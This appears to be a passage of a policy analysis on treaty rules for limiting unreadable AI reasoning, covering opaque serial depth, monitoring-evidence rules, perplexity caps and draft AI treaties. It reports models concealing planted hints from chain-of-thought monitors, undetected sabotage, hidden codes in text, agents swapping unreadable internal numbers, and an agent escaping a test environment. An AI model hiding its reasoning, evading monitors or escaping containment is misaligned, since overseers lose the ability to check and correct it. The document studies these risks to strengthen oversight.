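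Ordinary models would also eventually exceed the limit. Redwood estimates that depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token. If developers keep multiplying training computation by five each year, and expand models and data in the usual proportion, depth will rise about 22% a year. At that rate, models would go from a depth of 17,000 to more than 20,000 in about ten months. They would take nearly nine years to reach a limit of 100,000, which would still ban the 1,000-step system but would also allow the 60-layer model to loop 19 times.

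These numbers mean little without a fixed method of counting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, has a depth of 4,490. Their automatic calculator gives 5,728 because it misses some shortcuts. Redwood gets 1,954 for the same model, mostly because its gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate may replace several. If the calculator exceeded Redwood's figure by the same ratio for the 60-layer model, it would give the twice-looped version a depth of about 30,000, and the treaty would ban that version.

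As a partial remedy, Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of some open-weight model's depth, using the same method for both. A limit of ten times Gemma 3 1B's depth would be 19,540 by Redwood's count and 57,280 by the calculator's, but it would probably ban much the same systems under either method.

### Judging a design before training

Depth follows from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended deployment settings, all of which a company can specify before it trains anything. The DeepMind calculator takes a few seconds to run on the code of an untrained model. It gave a depth of 4,096 for an untrained design with 91 billion weights.

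Counting gates avoids two problems with testing behaviour. A behavioural test needs a finished model, and its result depends on how hard the testers work to bring out the model's abilities. They may miss an ability the model is hiding if they do too little, or teach it a new one if they do too much.

An early judgement can still go out of date. If the number of loops is adjustable, a company could declare 8 and later use 64, so inspectors would need a way to confirm the declared depth on working machines. The company would also have to declare its training recipe, since Redwood's conditions depend on it.

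Redwood Research calls the reliance on training a messy part of its definition and describes a simpler alternative, which treats any point where the model outputs only a few bits as readable. That rule would require much less judgement about training. But it would treat abstract chain of thought as readable, even though nobody can read its symbols, and it would count diffusion models as deep even when they pass on only text. For a treaty, the messier definition is probably better, as long as the parties can agree on who interprets it.

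### A false alarm: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Most of the measured depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, comes from a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of numbers. The model runs this procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 to the depth, so the procedure contributes 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. It handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it could not carry out any dangerous reasoning. Redwood accepts that this is a flaw in its definition.

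The invented treaty would allow the model, but housekeeping steps would use up 61% of its allowance, and a limit of 12,000 would ban it without good reason. The parties could exempt these steps when a developer shows that they involve little arithmetic and few learned weights. They could also permit larger gates, which would perform the whole procedure in one step, although a version that rescaled a much bigger table would still be a problem.

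Exemptions would be harder to decide for Kimi-K3, another open-weight model. Its form of attention (the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens) actually lengthens the unreadable path. Redwood finds this somewhat concerning, but less so than reaching the same depth by stacking layers. A committee would have to decide how much of the extra depth to count, and the definition includes no rule for that.

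### Agents that share internal numbers

The measure can also miss a loss of oversight. One agent can pass another the numbers it has stored for each token instead of writing a message. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting such transfers from tampering, describes a system that does this without extra training or a change of architecture. The receiving agent continues as if it had computed the numbers itself.

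Companies have a reason to adopt the practice. In one set of tests in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a trained method for sharing stored numbers beat text messages in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs.

Sharing stored numbers between copies of a model barely changes the depth. In an ordinary transformer, the numbers stored at layer 40 can affect only layer 40 and the layers above it, even when another copy of the model reads them. If 128 copies of the 60-layer model pool everything they have stored, the formula treats them as one model reading a text 128 times as long. The sequence term rises from 17 to 24, so each layer contributes 93 instead of 86, and the depth rises from 5,160 to 5,580. The treaty would allow the whole group, even though nobody could read what the copies were sharing.

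Redwood acknowledges this gap and suggests a second measure: the total FLOP (arithmetic operations) performed by all models connected without readable text in between. For the 128 agents, this total would rise about 128-fold. But it also rises in direct proportion to the computation each model does, so a treaty's cap on it would need revising far more often than a limit on depth would.

### Text that stops being readable

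A model can keep a low opaque serial depth even if its chain of thought turns into gibberish. Under Redwood's definition, the text still counts as readable if it began as human language and the developer used normal training methods, even when heavy rewards for correct answers have made it illegible. Redwood chose this rule because nobody can predict before training how far the text will drift. A developer can also train a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps, which leaves overseers less to read without increasing the depth.

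Another risk is that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might pick up a skill it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Redwood wants companies to disclose when they train models this way.

The parties could also require that the reasoning stay in clear English. Redwood Research is weakly against this, because companies would then train models to produce clean-looking reasoning, which might become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A more promising option is a paraphrase test, in which testers reword the model's reasoning as it works and check whether it still performs as well. A code hidden in the choice of words would probably not survive the rewording, so a drop in performance would suggest that the model was using one. But some models do worse because the rewording removes useful expressions of doubt. The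 test also needs a trained model, so it can't be used to decide in advance which designs to ban.

### Designing around the limit

A treaty that limited layers or loops per token would still allow very long unreadable paths. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) presents a design in which every token goes through a fixed number of layers, but part of the model passes its final numbers on to the next token. If that part has 30 layers, the unreadable path runs through 30,000 layers after 1,000 tokens. A limit based on Redwood's definition would not allow this, because the definition measures the longest path through the whole run. For the same reason, it also covers looped models whose later loops overwrite what the first loop stored. Zhang has not yet shown that the design improves reasoning.

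Companies could also obey the limit but use all the depth it allows. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) observe that leading models have stayed at around 100 layers for six years, and argue that developers would benefit from going deeper. In their experiments, greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at a small scale, and they project that it would make training 3.1 times as efficient at 10²⁶ FLOP. They hope eventually to build networks of ten million layers.

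At the width in the worked example, a 100-layer model has a depth of 8,600, so its developer could more than double the depth without breaking the rule. If the efficiency gains hold up, most developers would probably do so, and overseers could then see less of the models' reasoning. A lower limit would prevent this, but it would also ban more models that have caused no harm.

### Does greater depth mean less oversight?

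A limit on depth is worthwhile only if deeper models are harder to monitor, and the evidence so far is mixed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, changed the number of loops while keeping a model's weights fixed. They first tried the 2025 recurrent-depth model, but it made little use of the hints they planted and did not reliably follow instructions to hide them. They then ran two of ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally loop four times, with four, six and eight loops.

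In most of the tasks, the researchers gave the model the right answer disguised as the user's guess. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought admitted to relying on it. When the smaller Ouro model had instructions to conceal the hint, doubling the loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score on three tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
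| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable, although the depth had doubled there too. Changes in the models' accuracy did not explain the falls in score. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

These models were small, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, and six or eight loops took them beyond their normal setting. The comparison with ordinary models is even less reliable because those models had different training data. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a given increase in depth always reduces oversight by the same amount. Depth seems to give a model more opportunity to leave things out, and whether it does so depends on the task and the instructions.

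High opaque serial depth is even weaker evidence of injury, and can at most support a claim that a safeguard may be missing. Redwood Research proposes that companies report it and publish in advance what evidence would convince them that a deep design does not reduce monitorability. A treaty could similarly bar deployment above the depth limit unless the developer produces that evidence.

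## A rule on design, a test of results or a cap on ability

If a developer may exceed a depth limit by showing that its monitoring still works, the parties could instead drop the limit and require that evidence from every developer. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed such a rule in August 2026. Others in the same discussion wanted a rule on design in addition to the evidence requirement. In November, the leaders of OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models may become, whatever their design.

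### Showing that monitoring works

Under Hubinger's proposal, which opened the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, companies would deploy a model internally only if they could show that it was unable to carry out serious sabotage without their monitors noticing. The monitors could use any method the company uses in practice, such as reading the chain of thought or examining the model's internal numbers. The test is what the model could do undetected if it tried, so a record of good behaviour would not be enough.

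Hubinger thinks the most important argument in the risk reports that AI companies publish is that current models cannot yet commit sophisticated sabotage unnoticed. That argument depends heavily on the chain of thought, because models struggle to plan anything so difficult without writing down the details, and are not good at controlling what they write. A month later, the test results for Astra weakened both parts of the argument.

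Hubinger thinks neuralese is bad almost entirely because it could make sabotage easier to hide. Its defenders mostly answer that it will not, for instance because better tools will let overseers read the internal numbers. Hubinger says that if they are right, they should be able to show it. People who disagree about architecture could therefore accept the same rule. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring until it was stronger than the model again, or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. As a first step, Hubinger suggested a joint statement by the companies or a disclosure requirement, rather than a full ban.

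The rule would require developers to prove only that a safeguard still works. Nobody would need to find out whether the architecture, the rewards or the training data had made a model harder to monitor, which the public evidence on Astra does not settle. The rule would also apply to an ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had become gibberish, a problem that no limit on depth would prevent.

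One participant asked how anyone could still trust the argument in the risk reports after companies had failed to catch several serious incidents. The objection is fair, because a monitor can pass a test and still be useless if nobody runs it or acts on its warnings. Inspectors would therefore have to look at a company's daily monitoring as well as the monitoring it demonstrates.

### The case for deciding before training

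A critic in the discussion preferred Hubinger's rule to no commitment at all, but wanted companies to promise not to train neuralese models in the first place. This was partly because companies would be under pressure to release a model they had already spent a great deal of money on, and partly because evidence about monitoring can always be disputed. Staff could disagree about how hard the testers had tried, or about whether the test resembled the company's real work, and would have the same dispute over every new model. The critic expected the decision to lean towards deployment each time. Under a treaty, governments would have this dispute too, and the government whose company had built the model would have reasons to take the company's side.

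A rule on design moves the decision to when the company has only a plan, which is easy to give up. Inspectors can calculate opaque serial depth at that stage because they don't need a trained model to do it.

The critic also pointed out that tests cover only the behaviours somebody has thought to look for. Suppose a company tests for six kinds of sabotage and its monitors catch all six without a readable chain of thought. Someone reading the model's reasoning might have noticed a seventh kind that nobody had imagined. The test score cannot reflect that benefit, so a company that relied on scores alone would overestimate the safety of an unreadable model. Some people also argue that neuralese makes a model more likely to scheme, meaning to hide its real aims from its developers, and Hubinger's rule does not address that.

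### When proof comes too late

For a treaty, the critic's most important argument is about timing. A new design may hardly affect the first model that uses it, but make monitoring deteriorate faster over later generations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitors miss 2% of sabotage attempts by the current generation of models. That share rises by one percentage point per generation with the old design and by three with the new one. Tests can reliably tell the designs apart only when their miss rates differ by at least five points. The parties have agreed that missing more than 10% is unacceptable.

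| Generation | Missed with old design | Missed with new design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| 3 | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| 4 | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

The difference becomes clear only in the fourth generation, which is also the first in which monitors miss more than 10%. If a new generation appears every six months, the proof arrives 18 months after the first model with the new design. By then, companies may have built their software and training methods around that design. With the old design, monitors would first miss more than 10% in the tenth generation, so an early ban would have given researchers three more years to improve monitoring.

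The real evidence would probably be weaker than the evidence in the table. Once companies have switched to the new design, they are unlikely to pay for a fourth-generation model with the old one just to make the comparison, so testers would have to compare the new model with an estimate of the old design's figures.

This delay does the most damage to a treaty that bans a design only after somebody proves it harmful. Hubinger's rule would at least stop the fourth-generation model, since its monitors miss 11% of attempts and the rule applies whatever the cause. But the company would then have to find better monitoring quickly or return to a design it had abandoned 18 months earlier.

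Hubinger answered that it would be easier to get a company to drop a design from its next training run once there was clear evidence that the design was bad for monitoring. The critic agreed that evidence would help, but doubted that anyone could produce it before training the model, and so thought it was best to act right away, before companies had invested heavily and while there was political interest.

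Hubinger's answer works well for a design that does obvious damage in its first generation. Astra's jump in unwritten reasoning, whatever caused it, shows that large changes can appear within one generation. The critic has the better argument for a design that does its damage slowly. But governments would have to choose a rule before they knew which kind of design they were dealing with.

### Bans defined by the final outcome

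A ban can also come too late because of how it defines what it prohibits. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. Such a ban can take effect only after the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

The lawyer recommends banning measurable conditions that come before the harm. Nuclear arms control does this with thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Ordinary law often works this way too. Under the European Union's data protection law, regulators can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken into its systems.

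The lawyer argues that vague definitions are tolerable in most areas of law because society can absorb a wrong verdict. But companies would probably treat a vague AI ban the way multinationals treat tax law, obeying its letter while still doing perhaps 80% of what legislators wanted to prevent. Fines would not deter companies that could write them off as a cost of doing business.

A rule on design fits this advice, since an inspector can apply it before any accident. Hubinger's rule, which his critic calls "outcome-based", also fits, because the outcome is a test result that a company can obtain before any real sabotage. The lawyer's objection applies to a treaty that would list an architecture only after it had injured people.

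A depth limit would have a weaker basis than the plutonium threshold, because nobody knows how much opaque serial depth a model needs to plan an act of sabotage, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. A depth limit could be as precise as the plutonium threshold and still be too high or too low.

### Using both rules

The critic asked Hubinger whether a commitment could cover both monitoring and architecture. A rule on design would keep some of the most contentious models from reaching the tests and would give researchers more time to develop interpretability tools.

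The critic was also interested in replacing the pass mark with disclosure. Companies would report how well they could monitor the models they use internally, and an outside body might check their methods and the unredacted results. With no score to reach, a company would have less reason to game the tests and could include experimental ones that are too unreliable to be the basis for allowing deployment.

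The rules are worth combining because they suit different designs. A rule on design works best against long latent reasoning. One participant put the chance of such architectures becoming a problem at only about 25%, but still thought a ban was feasible and worthwhile. It was feasible because the architectures have a precise mathematical definition, and worthwhile because they could quickly become much more dangerous. Evidence about monitoring would be a better basis for decisions about models that loop only two or three times, and about any model whose text has drifted away from English.

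### OpenAI's proposal for a cap

The lawyer warned that if safety researchers failed to define what to ban, policymakers would choose the most measurable substitute, probably the amount of training computation. OpenAI has suggested a different measure. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people.

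The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

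Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. If it gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, or 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

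loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the n correct tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which published OpenAI's scores and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At that level, a model gives the correct token a probability of about one half on average. Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit until overseers reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

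In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for this. A limit on how low a model's perplexity may go would therefore restrain unwritten reasoning, which a chain-of-thought monitor cannot read, even in ordinary transformers. A ban on particular designs would not do this.

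But Pachocki and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. The result is notable because Pachocki had said in September that the causes of declining monitorability did not depend on architecture. It does not prove him wrong, since the study uses unwritten reasoning as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But it suggests that of two models with the same perplexity, one could be harder to monitor than the other, and a cap on perplexity alone would apply equally to both.

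### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

Loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the figures for four OpenAI models on a general measure of ability:

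| Model | Loss compared with GPT-4o | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, even though the models came out almost three years apart. A cap set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

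Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making the model any weaker.

Comparing the loss of different companies' models is difficult even when nobody cheats, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the loss formula is −91 for both. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 91/130 = 0.70 and 91/200 = 0.455, so the second would reach a common limit much sooner. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of their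 models had seen in training.

The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as it did with Astra, so a cap meant to protect monitoring could weaken it.

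Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring brings his version close to Hubinger's rule. It would also correct a mismatch between a cap on ability and the worry about architecture, since a cap on ability alone would stop a very capable model that wrote out all its reasoning but allow a less capable one that reasoned entirely in numbers.

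### The monitorability tax

Winter and a co-author argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny. Whether companies will accept that principle depends partly on what it costs them. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable the "monitorability tax", and weigh it against the benefit to society. Everyone may be better off if all developers keep readable designs, but each developer may fear that a competitor will switch to a cheaper one.

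Suppose a company charges $100 for a service that costs $80 to provide with a readable model. If an unreadable model would cost 5% less to run, switching would save $4 per sale. The company might give that up to keep a promise or protect its reputation. If switching would halve the cost to $40, a company that switched could cut its price to $70 and still make $30 per sale, while competitors who matched the price with readable models would lose $10. A voluntary agreement to use only readable models would be unlikely to last in that case.

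The evidence so far suggests that developers would lose much more efficiency by giving up some designs than others. Looping saved less than a fifth of the training computation in the *SMELT* study, whereas the wordless agents in the experiment Scribner cites saved most of their tokens. These savings are not directly comparable, and they may not carry over to the largest models. If they do, neuralese would be much harder than looping to give up voluntarily, even though it is much easier to define in a treaty.

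The *Issue Brief* published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, until interpretability methods give similar insight. The Forum calls the harm to monitoring a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning, but adds that other considerations may override its advice. The "all else equal" condition fails when latent reasoning is cheaper, and the Forum gives no figure for how much more a developer should be willing to pay to keep the chain of thought. The recommendation may not count against Astra, since a model that loops a few times still has to write to reason at length.

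Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage that their competitors don't share. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A national law would place the same burden on every developer in the country, but not on foreign competitors. If the burden is large, a government has good reason to want an international agreement before it imposes a strict rule at home.

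A large tax would also make an agreement dangerous to abandon. If companies kept to readable models for several years and the agreement then collapsed, they could put all their computing power into the forbidden designs at once, and abilities might jump before anyone had learned to monitor those designs. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on monitoring new architectures now, in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail. They also recommend that governments start building the means to verify an agreement before they know how large the tax will be.

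## Two draft AI treaties: prohibit before proof, or prohibit on a finding

An AI treaty has to settle what companies may do while nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, and two published drafts differ on this. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, would ban large training runs now and lift the ban once researchers know how to build such systems safely. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let companies keep building until government evaluators find that a model poses an unacceptable risk. Either draft could stop a particular architecture, though neither targets one.

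### The first compute cap

Both drafts start from the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require states to prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The prohibition covers development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, so OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. States would review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. A future international agency could lift the limit on "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

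Miotti counts new architectures among the improvements that let developers achieve more with less computation. The treaty deals with them by lowering the thresholds over time, and no article restricts the designs themselves.

### What the MIRI draft prohibits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it only to training, so companies could continue running the models they already have.

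| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and European Union law presumes a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP.

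The draft also bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, that definition would have the fault the lawyer found in outcome-based bans, because nobody could apply it in time. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by having the parties presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to prove only the size of a training run, not its danger.

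In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake now because they do not know where the edge is. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn a model's capabilities after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI admits that its proposed limit on computation is a gamble, since nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

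The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of a technical body that maintains the thresholds. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing before it could start. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15 countries that decided most matters by majority, and it treated 30 days without a reply as approval. Other countries could join the coalition and make recommendations, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Their main incentive to join is that only coalition members could own large clusters of AI chips.

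The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift it once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of success, experts agree the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a globally monitored project can do the building. The treaty articles include none of these conditions and only schedule a review conference every three years. Because changes require consensus, either the United States or China alone could keep the ban in place.

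### Would it reach a new architecture?

The draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. This includes research on training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

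A sufficiently powerful or efficient architecture would fall under these rules. The transformer probably would have, since the draft cites one estimate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. It is doubtful that looping would, because its savings in the *SMELT* study were much smaller. The draft does not restrict architectures for being hard to oversee. It uses "verification" to mean checking that countries keep the agreement, and an inspector can measure a training run without understanding how the model reasons.

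The draft has a second tool that suits architectures better. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body, and the draft's definition of AI methods includes architectures. Inspectors would check the code before a run began and could reject a new design because it was not on the list, without proof that it was harmful.

MIRI expects the whitelist to admit methods that existed before the agreement and to exclude later ones. Looped transformers and Coconut already exist, so an agreement signed now would probably admit both, but it would exclude a new design that made reasoning easier to read. The technical body could make exceptions, but the draft gives it no criteria for judging how well people can oversee a design.

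The whitelist would not apply to training runs below 10²² FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so a developer could train a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens and stay just under the limit. It could also train an existing model that uses 100 billion weights per token on another 16 billion tokens, perhaps to teach it to reason in numbers. Meta's researchers made Coconut in a similar way, by retraining the much smaller GPT-2. The research rules might still forbid such work, but no inspector would have to approve the run.

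### Who makes the finding in the conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends its own. Its proposal also uses a computation threshold, but AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the number. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the company's security and risk management, but would not stop the developer.

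The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below set limits. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or some other malfunction, member states must make sure that its development pauses.

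The pause applies to one model, so a competitor using the same architecture could continue until its own model failed an audit. The recommendation also mentions only development, so a government could comply and still leave an earlier version in service. A treaty against an architecture would need to extend the pause to deployment and require that a finding about one model trigger a review of others with the same design.

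The draft is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But development stops only if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on them. If evaluators cannot tell, the first rule would hold the model back and the second would let it proceed. Evaluators are especially likely to be unsure about a model whose reasoning they cannot read.

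Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are immature. Rewording a prompt can change a result significantly, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may not be dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti recommends first deciding what result would persuade policymakers to act, then designing a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help. For an architecture, the equivalent might be a trial in which experienced overseers try to catch staged sabotage by two models that differ only in design.

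### One invented design under both drafts

Suppose a company invents an architecture that reasons in numbers and needs only a third of the usual training computation. In tests, monitors catch 90% of sabotage attempts by the company's current model but 70% of those by models with the new design. The company plans to build a small trial model, then a medium-sized one, then a flagship. Suppose also that the safety institutes have set their threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

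| Step | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the design | Restricted if officials consider a threefold saving "dramatic" | No restriction |
| Trial, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed | No audit |
| Medium model, 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Blocked, because the design is not on the whitelist | No audit |
| Flagship, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited, whatever the design | Audited, and paused if the institutes find the risk unacceptable |

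The MIRI draft blocks the medium model without anyone looking at the sabotage tests, so it would block the model even if monitors caught 99% of attempts. The draft is weakest at the research stage, because the company may not know how much computation the design saves until it has run the trial. Officials could then ban further work, but the company's staff would already know that the design worked. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries.

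But if the company trained its flagship before the agreement took effect, the MIRI draft would let it keep running the model and would only limit how much further training the company could do. OpenAI has already trained Astra, so an agreement that took effect tomorrow would stop it from training a successor of the same size but would let it keep running Astra.

Under the conditional treaty, evaluators first see the design when the company is training its most expensive model, which is when critics of Hubinger's proposal expected companies to resist hardest. The evaluators know that monitors miss three times as many sabotage attempts as before. But the treaty does not define an unacceptable risk, and the company can reply that its model has never sabotaged anything outside a test. If the institute demands a safety case, the company has to explain why catching 70% of attempts is enough, and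 it may well fail. If the institute does not demand one, the company could keep training during the dispute.

The conditional treaty can handle some cases that the MIRI whitelist cannot. Under it, evaluators could stop an ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish and clear a new architecture that monitors found easy to read.

### Lists of forbidden behaviour

Governments could also ban specific AI uses and behaviours without mentioning computation or design. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal, takes this approach. Its examples include uses such as mass surveillance and behaviours such as self-replication.

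A group of Chinese and Western scientists had drawn up a shorter list the year before. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. It would also rule out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would or could cross those other lines.

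The line on deception is the most relevant to architecture because, like Hubinger's rule, it concerns what a model can do. The invented design would not cross it just by being unreadable, since a model can be hard to understand without misleading anyone. But IDAIS wants developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. This would be very hard for a developer that cannot follow its model's reasoning, but the requirement, interpreted strictly, might also stop many readable models.

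### Is computation a good stand-in for design?

The amount of computation used to train a model reveals very little about its architecture. No one can tell from a FLOP count whether a model is looped or is an ordinary one with more layers, or whether it writes out its reasoning.

The usual reply is that computation is only a first filter. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so governments can track them, and a company can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts. Scholefield and colleagues considered architecture as an additional criterion, but cited a 2024 judgement that it was "hard to quantify". Part of it can now be quantified as opaque serial depth. Their treaty lets the institutes add other measures to the threshold, so the institutes could audit every model above a certain depth, however little computation it took to train.

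A training threshold also misses computation used after training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a rapid increase in the computation companies' models use when deployed could "derail" governance through training thresholds. A company could increase this computation by, for example, raising the number of loops in an adjustable looped model. The MIRI whitelist would probably not prevent this, because the draft's definition of AI methods excludes anything that does not change a trained model's weights.

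### Thresholds that wear away

Any fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

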